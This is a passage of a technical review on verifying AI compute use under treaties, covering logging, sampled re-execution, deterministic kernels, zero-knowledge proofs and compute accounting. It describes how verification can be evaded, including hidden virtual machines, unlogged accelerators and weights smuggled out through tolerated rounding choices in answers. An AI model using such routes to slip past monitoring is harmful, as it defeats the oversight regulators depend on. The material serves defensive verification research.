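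PeerReview also detects only faults that affect a message to an honest machine, so two of the operator's accelerators can train a forbidden model together without any outsider receiving a message that reveals it. Replay cannot show that an input was true. If a weather station reports a gale as a light breeze, its log is still consistent. Witnesses may also selfishly skip checks to save their own resources. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) presents a successor to PeerReview designed for systems with such participants. This problem matters less in AI governance, where the verifier presumably wants to check.

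### Accountable virtual machines

PeerReview requires programmers to adapt each application to it. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) removes this requirement by recording a whole virtual machine from outside. The log contains the messages and every other event that could make a second run differ from the first, such as the exact point at which a timer interrupted the program. An auditor with the same starting software can replay the entire run.

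The auditor does not need to trust the recording program, even though it runs on the other party's computer. If a cheat modifies the program, either the log does not match the signed hashes the auditor received with earlier messages, or it contains the messages the machine really sent. If no honest run of the agreed software could have produced those messages, the replay fails whatever else the log contains.

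The main test was on cheating in the online shooting game Counterstrike. Haeberlen and colleagues downloaded 26 cheats from internet forums and found that players had to install every one inside the virtual machine, where a replay would expose it. They ran four of the cheats, and all four cheating players failed the audit while the honest players passed. But only four of the 26 would be detectable no matter how someone rewrote them, because they made the game do something impossible, such as firing more shots than the player had. A cheat that aims the player's gun could instead run on a separate device that sends false mouse movements, which the replay would accept as ordinary input.

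Recording reduced the game's frame rate by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames per second, and added about 5 milliseconds to the round-trip time for messages. The compressed log grew by 148 megabytes an hour. Auditing a log of 2,216 seconds of play took 2,031 seconds, nearly as long as the play itself.

No one seems to have built either system for an AI cluster, and accountable virtual machines face two obstacles there. The prototype could use only one processor core, because replaying a program that runs on several cores at once has much higher overhead, but AI training uses thousands of accelerators. A full audit would also need about as much computing power as the original work, so a verifier auditing a run on 10,000 accelerators would need about 10,000 more.

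An auditor can instead check only parts of the log. Haeberlen and colleagues tried this on a database server, taking a snapshot every five minutes so that an audit could start from any snapshot. The work was roughly proportional to the length of log checked, plus a fixed amount for fetching the snapshot, which included about 530 megabytes of memory. But an error in an unchecked part can affect everything that follows without later checks detecting it. If an operator replaced a model's weights between two snapshots, only a check of that interval would fail, because later checks would start from snapshots that already contained the new weights.

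### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction p of the records are false, and the verifier picks one at random. The chance that it is true is 1 − p. If the verifier makes n independent picks, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance that random checks expose falsified records depends on the number of records sampled and the fraction falsified, not on the total number of records. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 samples, which have a 96% chance of exposing a prover that falsified 0.1% of its records. A 95% chance requires about 3/p samples, where p is the fraction falsified.

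At peak speed, the hypothetical operator could do about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and a forbidden run is 0.32% of that. Checking about 945 random samples gives a 95% chance of finding the run, and checking about 1,450 gives a 99% chance.

These figures hold only if the verifier weights its sample by computation. If a year's log has a million entries and the forbidden run is one of them, 945 picks from the list of entries have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. The verifier can't rely on the logged sizes to give larger entries more weight, because the operator could understate the size of the false one. It can instead pick a random accelerator and a random moment in the year, and demand the matching record. The chance of picking the forbidden run then depends on how much accelerator time it used, whatever size the operator logged. At 40% of peak speed, the run would take up 0.8% of all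 accelerator time, and about 375 samples would be enough.

If each record covers one minute of one accelerator's work, recomputing 945 records takes about 16 accelerator-hours, compared with the 87.6 million in a year. This assumes that the verifier can recompute one accelerator's share separately.

The verifier can also spread the samples over the year, at about 2.6 a day. If the operator trains the forbidden model on 100 accelerators for 116 days, each sample has a 1% chance of landing on the run. The verifier then has an even chance of sampling the run within its first 27 days, when it is less than a quarter complete. If the operator uses all its accelerators at once, the run lasts only 28 hours and the verifier takes about three samples. Any one of them would expose the run, though perhaps only after it ends.

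### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that a check catches every false record it examines. If it catches only half of them, the verifier needs twice as many samples, or about 1,890. A check's reliability depends mostly on how exactly the verifier can recompute the work.

Random checking also depends on the operator being unable to predict the sample. The operator must commit to its records before the verifier chooses which ones to check, or it could make only those accurate. The verifier must also treat a missing record as a failed check, because otherwise the operator could claim to have lost the records that would incriminate it.

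The last assumption is that the forbidden work is in the log. Sampling the log can expose false entries, but it cannot reveal work that was never logged. To find work on hidden accelerators, or on ones logged as idle, the verifier needs evidence from outside the log, such as captured network traffic.

### A prover that is afraid of exposure

A 95% chance of detection would be unacceptable if a single undetected violation were all that mattered. But the prover also risks being caught, so whether 95% is enough depends on how the prover weighs that risk.

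*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies groups that compute a joint result from private inputs, as in an auction with secret bids. Earlier work mostly assumed either that everyone follows the procedure, though they may try to learn more than they should from what they see, or that some participants will do anything to defeat it. Methods designed for the first case give weak protection, while those designed for the second are slow. Aumann and Lindell introduce an adversary in between, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They think this describes many companies, institutions and governments, for which the embarrassment and loss of reputation would be too damaging.

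They guarantee that the honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In one of their methods, one party prepares ten scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens nine at random to check that they are correct. Someone who tampers with one copy escapes detection only if that copy is the one left unopened, so ε is about 0.9.

Cankaya applies the idea to rival states and argues that cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection times the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. In symbols, the condition is εL > G, where L is the loss and G the gain. The full argument has five premises:

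1. Exposure would cost the prover something it values.
2. Any attempt to cheat has at least probability ε of failing a check, and the prover believes this.
3. Others will accept a failed check as proof of cheating.
4. They will respond with a penalty that costs the prover L.
5. By the prover's own estimate, εL is greater than G.

If all five hold, a self-interested prover won't cheat. The penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain at ε = 0.95, but more than twice the gain at ε = 0.5.

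The penalty needed to deter a cheat depends heavily on how much of its gain it keeps after being caught. If it loses the gain, the condition becomes εL > (1 − ε)G, and at ε = 0.95 a penalty of about 5% of the gain is enough. Aumann and Lindell distinguish two versions of their definition in the same way, and remark that bank robbery is easier to deter if robbers can't keep the money. AI training is closer to the case where the cheat keeps its gain, because an operator can copy the finished weights before anyone confronts it. Early detection could reduce the gain by stopping the run before it finishes.

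Layered checks may catch fewer attempts to cheat than they would if they were independent. Three independent checks that each catch half of all attempts together catch 87.5%, and Cankaya argues that a verifier can keep adding layers until cheating is no longer worth the risk. But he also points out that a state could secretly build a replica of the whole system and practise on it. The state would then use only an attack that had already beaten all the layers together, so the checks would no longer be independent.

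Another weakness is that an honest participant who catches cheating in Aumann and Lindell's original model can't prove it to anyone else, as *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) observes. In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi extended the model to give that participant evidence any third party can check. Signed roots provide similar evidence when a record doesn't match its hash. They are less helpful when a recomputation gives a different result from the log, because a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software could also cause the difference.

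If 0.1% of honest records fail for such reasons, a sample of 945 will include about one innocent failure. The verifier could excuse one failure per sample, but a forbidden run has only about an 80% chance of causing at least two. A prover that knows about the allowance can also pass off a real violation as a malfunction. Treating every malfunction as a violation, however, would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing in advance on a procedure for revealing more and more information until both sides can tell error from malice. He leaves the design of that procedure open, though much of the deterrence argument depends on it.

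Solid evidence also protects honest provers. *A Case for the Accountable Cloud* (Haeberlen, 2009) notes that when something goes wrong in a rented data centre, the customer and the provider often can't tell which of them caused it. An operator with a complete log can show that it wasn't responsible.

Deterrence fails altogether if the prover doesn't mind exposure. A state may intend to leave the agreement as soon as its model is finished, or expect the model to make it too powerful to punish. It may also believe its rivals would rather ignore a violation than lose the treaty. In each case L is small compared with G, and more sampling won't change that. The verifier would then need to detect the run early enough to stop it.

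### Who keeps the plaintext, and for how long

In the designs by Cankaya and his co-authors, the verifier keeps the hashes and the prover keeps the records themselves in plaintext. The verifier therefore needs little storage. One 32-byte root a minute comes to 17 megabytes a year, and even a separate hash for each of the 5.3 billion records would take only 168 gigabytes.

The prover has to store much more. If each of its 10,000 accelerators produces 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, the text alone comes to 1.3 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). According to Cankaya and colleagues, chatbots usually send each token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. Storing this traffic exactly as sent would take about 64 petabytes a year, although the formatting is repetitive and should compress well. The prover may also delete anything it can reproduce exactly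 on demand.

Training produces fewer but larger records. A snapshot of a model with 10^11 parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, and the additional data needed to resume training can make it several times larger. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP lasts 69 hours, so hourly snapshots of the weights alone would take up about 14 terabytes.

Once the prover deletes a record, the verifier can no longer check it. If records are kept for 90 days, the verifier must sample each day's records within 90 days, and the prover must keep any challenged record until the matter is settled. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping PeerReview's logs for at least several months, so that a machine can't escape investigation by falsely appearing offline until its logs are deleted. Evidence already collected remains valid after the log is deleted.

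Keeping records longer also lets the verifier recheck them with better software, so a prover that disguises a workload today must also fool the software of several years from now. But the records include customers' conversations, and keeping them for years conflicts with promises and laws that require their deletion. Because each record includes a random number, once the operator deletes both the record and the number, the remaining hash gives no practical way to recover or confirm what the customer wrote.

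If the prover holds the only copy, a fire could also destroy the evidence. Since a missing record counts as a failed check, an honest prover has good reason to keep backups. The verifier could hold an encrypted copy instead, but it might one day steal the key or break the encryption. Cankaya's design doesn't allow confidential data to leave the site even in encrypted form, so the verifier's checking equipment has to be on site.

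## Re-execution: checking that the declared computation happened

A commitment prevents a record from being changed later but doesn't show that the record is true. To check this, the verifier samples a record, runs the declared model on the declared input, and compares the result with the recorded output. Two honest runs of the same calculation often give slightly different results, even though AI computation is arithmetic on known numbers, so an honest record can fail an exact comparison. Much of the research on re-execution is about how to handle these differences.

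### Rerunning an answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the service picks a token, usually partly at random. The random numbers come from a generator whose output depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. The record of a request must therefore contain the prompt, the answer, the hash of the model's weights, the settings and the seed.

The verifier can check a recorded answer without generating it again token by token. It feeds the model the prompt and the answer together, and a single pass, called prefill, gives the scores at every position. The verifier then checks whether each recorded token is the one that the scores and the seed would have selected. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prefill handles three to five times as many tokens per second as ordinary generation. An early mismatch also doesn't disrupt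 the rest of the comparison, because the verifier judges each token given the recorded text before it.

Some earlier methods compare only the model's internal values and ignore how the service chose the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could then write any filler text, pass it through the right model once, and record values that match. In governance, this would let an operator declare a day of customer service, produce the matching values in perhaps a third of the time, and use its accelerators for something else. Checking the tokens against the seed prevents this, since filler text would not contain the tokens that the seed selects.

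### Rerunning a stretch of training

A training run is usually too long to repeat in full, so the verifier reruns a stretch between two saved checkpoints. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a system that uses this method to enforce limits on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of each run with its checkpoints, data and settings. Inspectors would collect the logs from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which run each hash came from. Rerunning parts of the transcript would show whether it was genuine.

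To rerun a stretch of training, the verifier needs the starting weights, the data in its original order, the settings, and the optimiser's working values. The optimiser is the program that decides how far to adjust each weight. In the widely used Adam optimiser, the working values take up twice as much space as the weights.

The hypothetical operator needs 69 hours for a training run of 10^24 FLOP if its 10,000 accelerators run at 40% of peak speed. If it saves a checkpoint every hour, repeating the training between two checkpoints takes all 10,000 accelerators an hour, or 100 accelerators about four days. Checking a single training step takes much less computation. For a model with 10^11 parameters and 4 million tokens per step, one accelerator could repeat a step in 100 minutes. But an hour of training contains 6,000 such steps, and if the operator had secretly swapped the weights during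 one of them, checking any of the other 5,999 would not reveal it.

Proof-of-Learning (2021) addresses this by rerunning the stretches in which the weights changed most. Honest training tends to change weights gradually, so a sudden swap should stand out. Spreading the swap over many steps would give random checks more chances to find it. Proof-of-Training-Data, a later method that Shavit co-developed, tests whether a checkpoint has partly memorised the data the model supposedly just trained on. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) objects that both methods lack rigorous guarantees and that other researchers have demonstrated practical attacks.

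*Verde* itself is for a customer who pays two companies to train the same model. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out which is wrong:

1. Each company sends the referee hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one on which they differ.
2. Both companies rerun the stretch just before that point, with checkpoints closer together. They repeat this until the dispute concerns a single training step.
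3. Each company sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation on which the companies disagree.
4. If they agree on its inputs but not on its output, the referee performs that one operation itself.

The customer gets the right result as long as one company is honest. With 20 checkpoints per round, each company has to repeat less than 6% of the training during a dispute. However, the search needs two complete runs to compare. To get the same guarantee for a run at the compute cap, a verifier would have to perform another 10^24 FLOP.

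### Why honest reruns differ

Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition matters. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Accelerators usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so the real discrepancies are much smaller, but a model performs billions of these additions for each token.

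The order of the additions depends on the kernel, the routine that performs one operation on an accelerator. A kernel for matrix multiplication splits long sums into pieces so that many parts of the chip can work at once, then adds the pieces together. The software library chooses a kernel based on the shape of the matrices, which depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. An answer can therefore change because other customers are using the service at the same time.

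The hardware also matters. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the basic adding circuit in Nvidia's A100 adds eight products at a time to the running total, and that this arrangement differs between generations of chips. Chips also differ in how they approximate functions such as exponentials.

These differences usually matter only when two candidate tokens have almost the same score. A tiny error can then change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output depends on that token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, with random selection switched off. The model still produced 80 different answers.

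Each training step inherits the rounding errors of the one before. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of GPU can have about the same overall accuracy but make very different predictions. A verifier that tolerates differences therefore has to keep each stretch of training it re-runs short.

### Tolerating the difference

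Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each recorded token is from the one the verifier would have chosen. They assume a common way of picking tokens, in which the service adds a random number to each score and takes the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the random number the seed produces for it, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. The verifier calculates these totals itself and subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest one. If "river" has a total of 12.31, "stream" has 12.30 and the record contains "stream", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 3 would be very hard to explain that way. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from runs it knows to be honest.

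The experiments used two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Each model generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations. Some configurations ran the computation as declared but used different GPUs or software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as storing the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which saves memory and computation but makes the model less accurate.

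More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing), with false alarms limited to 1%. The 4-bit models could be detected with an AUC above 0.999 from as few as 300 tokens. Subtler faults, such as storing the model's short-term memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

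The method did less well when the verifier accepted a wide range of honest set-ups. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the basic score then failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though it succeeded when prover and verifier used the same hardware and software. One honest software package differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit fault did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison for this model. A verifier would also have to decide which differences to allow. The main experiments didn't include an approved model trained slightly further to remove its refusals, an obvious way to break the approved-model rule.

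A variant compares compressed copies of the model's internal values, and needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit models. It requires the operator to store a little extra data, often less than a byte per token when both sides use the same hardware. Because it doesn't check how the service chose the tokens, Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with the token test where the stakes are high.

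A prover can exploit any variation in output that the verifier tolerates. If the verifier accepts both "river" and "stream", the prover can send a hidden bit by choosing between them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies an attacker who controls a company's servers and smuggles out the model's weights in this way. The proposed defence logs every request, reruns a random sample on a separate server, and flags tokens that rounding errors alone would be unlikely to produce. It assumes that the log and the checking server are secure, and that the attacker can't predict the sample or send data by another route.

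For the 30-billion-parameter model, the defence cut the information an attacker could send undetected to under 0.5%, so a theft that would take one day without it would take more than 200 days. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, so if the percentage refers to that maximum, the attacker could still send just under 0.1 bit per token.

That still lets a large operator leak a lot of data. If the invented operator's accelerators each produce 1,000 tokens a second, 0.5% of the maximum is about 860,000 bits per second. Sending out a 200-gigabyte model would take three weeks at that rate, compared with under three hours without the defence. Two sites could hardly train a model together this way, because each exchange of weights would also take three weeks. But a hidden service could send out about 27,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, by disguising them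 as rounding errors in other users' answers.

### Making the rerun exact

Requiring the rerun to match every bit removes this channel. The direct way to achieve such a match is to make the software add numbers in the same order every time. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that give the same result whatever the batch size. According to Cankaya, they reduce throughput by about 20%, which for the invented operator is the output of 2,000 accelerators. The Chinese company DeepSeek described kernels with the same property in its April 2026 report on DeepSeek-V4, and claims they add very little overhead.

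Neither result by itself makes different types of GPU produce the same results. Arun and colleagues' library, RepOps, does this by fixing the order of addition on any suitable chip. It let them reproduce results bit for bit across different GPUs, but it slowed the models considerably. On an A100, a Llama model with a billion parameters took 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train. An 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer to run and 126% longer to fine-tune. RepOps also requires 32-bit numbers, which use more memory than the formats large models normally use, and each run has to fit on one GPU.

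*Optimistic Verifiable Training*, as Arun and colleagues summarise it, instead has the trainer calculate in higher precision and record which way it rounded in doubtful cases, so that the verifier can round the same way. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and produced 18 megabytes of rounding data per step. The method assumes that discrepancies are always small enough for the extra precision to absorb, which Arun and colleagues say nobody can guarantee.

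Cankaya leaves the operator's software unchanged and records the conditions that determine the order of addition. He ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families repeatedly on Nvidia GPUs. Results were identical to the last bit when he didn't change the GPU type, software, number format, batch size or division of work between GPUs. The exceptions were some compressed models whose kernels used atomic addition, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on small variations in timing, so nobody can reproduce it. Cankaya says such kernels have become rare in software for running models.

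He then wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor, and tested it on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. For one of the two main types of block in the model, the program reproduced every intermediate number on four types of GPU. For the other, more complicated type, it matched all 71 million numbers he compared on an A100. It also reproduced a complete pass through the model on an A100, though only for short texts. The main failure was on short inputs to the H100, where Nvidia's library sometimes used a proprietary kernel that he had not modelled.

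*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced matrix multiplication from three generations of Nvidia GPUs on a CPU, without loss of precision. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training and inference, but a full rerun also has to reproduce the other operations.

Because the verifier checks only a sample, even slow imitation may be practical. Cankaya estimates the computation needed for 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, answered by a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The total is 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or about an hour on one of the invented operator's accelerators at peak speed. Three server processors could do the same arithmetic in a day. Imitating the GPU's order of addition multiplies the work by at least ten, so the verifier would need about 30 processors. With ten times as many requests and much longer texts, the estimate rises to about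 2,750 processors. The current program is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed.

Exact matching can also reveal undeclared work on a declared machine. If a server processes 17 requests together but the operator reports 16, the extra request may change the order of addition and therefore the results of the other requests. Kernels whose results don't depend on batch size would hide this difference, so Cankaya suggests that a prover could be required to use kernels that preserve it. The check can still miss extra requests during prompt processing, because in his tests batch size stopped affecting the results above about 4,000 tokens. One usage study he cites puts the average prompt at 5,400 tokens. The check is more reliable while the model is generating its answer, when different batch sizes gave the same result only occasionally, and less often as the text grew longer.

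Exact reruns of large-scale training are further away. Cankaya tested only inference, and training uses atomic addition in more places, including in one version of FlashAttention, a popular set of kernels. To rerun training exactly on many accelerators, a verifier must also combine results across machines in a fixed order. Deterministic alternatives exist, and Cankaya says leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to debug. That should help a verifier, but no outsider has yet reproduced a large training run bit for bit.

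### A software stack that keeps changing

Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact comparison works when the model, software and hardware all stay fixed. They expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services mix several types of GPU, use custom kernels and change their software. *EigenAI* (2026) likewise concludes that deterministic inference requires everyone to use the same GPU architecture. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%, although the update from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

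Cankaya's reply is that the verifier doesn't need the conditions to stay the same, only to know what they were. The operator would record:

- the type of accelerator;
- the exact weights, in the number format used;
- how it divided the work between accelerators;
- the version of every relevant piece of software, including custom kernels;
- the batch size at each pass through the model.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per pass. Servers that process new prompts and partly written answers together also have to record each request's stage and the length of its text.

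This answers the objection for a prover that has to cooperate. A treaty or a regulator could require the operator to keep every version of its software, including kernels it regards as trade secrets, for as long as it keeps the records. The verifier then either reruns the old software on the same type of chip or extends the imitation program to cover it. Extending the program could become a lot of work if a company writes new kernels every month, because the verifier would have to model any new rounding behaviour they introduce.

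A customer checking a cloud provider usually has no such powers and can't insist on knowing the batch size, so a statistical test is more realistic. A treaty verifier could also fall back on a statistical test for software that uses atomic addition, but this would leave the hidden channel partly open.

### Proof instead of repetition

A zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier check a calculation without repeating it or seeing the private data it uses. The prover claims to know secret values w for which C(x, w) = y. For a chatbot, x is the prompt, y is the answer, w contains the weights and C is the structure of the model. The prover expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations, commits to the values in them, and answers random challenges from the verifier. If the values don't satisfy the equations, the prover has a negligible chance of passing. The verifier learns that the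 claim is true and nothing else about w.

The drawback is that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the original calculation, by Arun and colleagues' estimate. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. A verifier who already has a finished 2,000-token answer could in principle check all of it with one such proof. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate of 18 days for an answer of that length, based on the zkLLM result, but it assumes a separate proof for every token.

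The figures published since then are not clearly better. Karvonen and colleagues report 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in ZKTorch, a 2025 system that converts many kinds of model into a form suitable for proofs. In his 2026 system overview, Cankaya still uses zkLLM's 803 seconds as the reference point for large language models and lists no proof for a larger model. He cites a survey reporting that specialised hardware cuts proving time by a factor of 10 to 100. Proofs of training are even slower. Arun and colleagues report about 15 minutes for one training step of a small network.

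Proving only a sample of the computations makes these times more manageable. At 803 seconds each, 3,200 proofs would take 30 A100s about a day. Cankaya therefore thinks that proofs could already give useful statistical guarantees, though they remain his fallback. Thirty GPUs is a small share of an operator's 10,000, but the 803-second figure is for a model with 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger.

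Another problem is that these proofs use whole numbers and only approximate what the accelerator did. The approximation hardly affects the model's quality, but it can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens, so a proof might not match an honest record. Including the GPU's exact rounding in the proof would solve this, but Cankaya describes that as an open problem. The proofs for language models also reveal the model's structure, which companies often keep secret. A 2025 method hides the structure, but only for a kind of network used mainly on images.

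### False alarms and the cause of a mismatch

Cankaya expects a full verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one check in 10,000 wrongly reports a problem, a million checks a day would produce 100 false alarms. Real violations are presumably rare, so almost every alarm would be false and inspectors would soon stop taking them seriously.

The rate is uncertain. The abstract of the paper by Rinberg and colleagues gives a false-positive rate below 10^-2, while the paper's list of contributions gives 10^-2 per cent, a hundred times lower. At one in 100, the same million checks would produce 10,000 false alarms. The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a check. If the rate is one in 10,000 per token, about 6% of honest 600-token answers will contain at least one flagged token.

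The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to check fewer records. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, a verifier that needs only 3,200 samples a day would see one about every three days. The verifier could also respond to an alarm by checking another record from the same server. If errors were independent, a million daily checks would then produce two false alarms in a row about once in 100 days. But errors often aren't independent. For example, one wrong entry for a software version would make every record from that server fail. Requiring a second failure also helps a prover that falsifies only isolated records, since the neighbouring records would pass.

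A verifier that runs an ordinary statistical test every day and acts on the first alarm will eventually accuse an honest prover. Statisticians have developed tests whose error rate holds however often someone checks the data. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies them to answers that may conceal a model's weights.

Exact matching rules out rounding as an explanation for a mismatch, but a hardware fault, a wrong log entry or a bug in the verifier's program can still cause one. Cankaya calls for an investigation when a rerun gives the wrong output or the two sides' checking computers produce different results, but does not specify the procedure.

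Rinberg and colleagues send serious discrepancies to the company's security team for a deeper audit. This works inside one company, where the team can examine everything, but a rival state won't have that access. Once the verifier has rerun a stretch of training, the search in *Verde* could help by narrowing a disagreement to one operation that a third party could repeat. Repeating it would show whose arithmetic was wrong but not why, since a faulty chip and a deliberate change can produce the same wrong number.

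A dishonest verifier could also abuse an investigation to extract the prover's secret data. It could make its equipment fail whenever a certain bit of that data is 1, and learn the bit from whether a verdict appears. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of such failures, beyond which the verifier comes under suspicion.

Exact reruns make some mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose the operator's log gives a batch size of 16, the rerun doesn't match, and the verifier finds that a batch size of 17 reproduces every bit. This is strong evidence that the server processed an unreported request. In Cankaya's experiments, the result depended on the number of other requests in a batch but never on their text, so the rerun can't show what the extra request was. It may have been a customer's question that a logging error left out, or part of a hidden workload. To clear itself, the operator would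 have to produce the request from evidence it had already committed to, such as the captured network traffic.

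## Completeness: showing that no undeclared work was done

Re-execution can confirm every computation in an operator's log and still miss a workload the operator never logged. If the log lists 100 accelerators as idle while they train a forbidden model, every computation the verifier reruns will still match, because an idle entry records no computation to rerun.

### A second virtual machine on the same server

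This gap exists even on a server that passes attestation. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second, unreported virtual machine beside the attested one. The isolation that protects users from the operator would also hide the second workload, because neither virtual machine can read anything about the other, and the attested machine's report would stay the same.

Requiring a report from every accelerator instead of every service would help. An accelerator with a confidential mode has its own key, so the verifier could keep a list of keys and insist that each one appears in exactly one approved service. The second virtual machine would then have no accelerator to use, unless the operator took one from the declared service between reports. Frequent reports at unpredictable times would make that harder. But the list can include only accelerators the verifier knows about, and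 older accelerators may not have keys.

An operator could reach the cap with a small fraction of its accelerators missing from the list. One per cent of them would take 116 days at peak speed (10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds), or 289 days at 40% of peak. Over a full year, 32 accelerators would be enough at peak speed, or 79 at 40% of peak. With eight accelerators to a server, 32 accelerators are four of the operator's 1,250 servers.

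### The accounting argument

Compute accounting, the register of chip use that Scher and Thiergart suggest, approaches the problem by subtraction. The argument has three premises:

1. The verifier knows about every accelerator the operator can use.
2. It knows the most work each of them can do.
3. Declared work, or proof of idleness, explains all of that capacity.

If all three hold, there was no capacity left for undeclared work. In practice each holds only approximately, so the verifier gets an upper limit:

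hidden work ≤ (K − D) + U.

K is the most computation the known accelerators could have done in the period, D is the part the verifier can explain, and U is the most that unknown accelerators could have done. For the invented operator, K is 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year. To rule out even one forbidden run, the right-hand side has to stay below 10^24 FLOP.

The second premise has the best support. Manufacturers publish the speed of each type of chip, and a verifier with access to the machines can test a sample. The rule must specify how to count operations, because many accelerators perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Evidence for the first premise comes from sales records, factories and satellites.

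The third premise is hard to establish even at a site the verifier can inspect. If the accelerators run honest work at 40% of peak speed all year, declared work accounts for only 40% of K. That leaves 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP unaccounted for, enough for 190 forbidden runs, even though the operator has done nothing wrong. Counting operations is therefore far too crude, and the verifier must instead show that the declared work kept each accelerator occupied.

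Cankaya and colleagues rely on this version of the argument, reasoning that if enough random checks succeed, the prover would not have had the time or free machines for anything else. The verifier could test this by rerunning sampled work on the same type of accelerator and comparing the running time with the logged time. Cankaya's system overview also suggests simulating how much memory and computing power the declared work needs, and comparing the result with the tokens or training updates the machines produced. But a forbidden run at 40% of peak takes only 0.8% of the operator's accelerator time, so it could go unnoticed if honest running times vary by a few per cent. Cankaya refers to unpublished research by others on such accounting, and Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems that have no settled design.

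### Chip counters and compute budgets

An accelerator's performance counters could in principle let the verifier measure all the work it did, declared or not, if the operator can't falsify or reset them and the verifier may read them. But access to counters conflicts with privacy, as Nvidia's confidential mode illustrates. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attack, which uses such counters to recover secrets from protected programs. An hourly total would presumably reveal much less than continuous readings, but the chip would have to release only that total.

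A compute budget would limit the work instead of measuring it. The accelerator would stop after a set number of operations unless it received a new signed licence. If each licence covered 10^20 FLOP, an accelerator at peak speed would need a new one about every 28 hours, and the number of licences issued would cap the total work. This would also help with the first premise, because an accelerator in a secret warehouse would stop when its licence ran out.

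A budget doesn't determine what the operator uses a licence for. An operator could obtain licences for customer service and use 1% of them for training, and the total would still be correct. The licensing mechanism also has to be in the chip and resist removal. James Petrie published a firmware design for such licences in 2024, but older accelerators may lack the security features it would need.

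### Power and network totals

Meters outside the accelerators make it unnecessary to trust the chips' own power readings. As a rough guide, 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs and the equipment around them draw about 10 megawatts. An H100 is about as fast as one of the invented operator's accelerators, so running 100 of the operator's would add roughly 100 kilowatts, or 1% of the total. A good meter can measure that difference, but it is hard to predict within 1% how much power the declared work alone should draw, because power use varies with the model, the number of requests and the cooling.

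A meter gives much stronger evidence about equipment that should be off. If the operator declares that a hall with 1,000 accelerators is shut down, and the hall has its own power supply, a reading near zero leaves little doubt that the declaration is true. The verifier must still establish that no second cable or generator powers the hall.

Network totals are useful mainly for finding hidden services. A service on 100 undeclared accelerators sends answers to somebody, which adds roughly 1% to the site's outgoing text. Hidden training inside the site needs to send nothing out until the model is finished. Gloria Z suggests both kinds of telemetry for finding discrepancies between declarations and activity across a data centre, but is unsure how much detail they can provide. (The pattern of power use over time can also help to tell training from inference.)

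### Timed questions about memory

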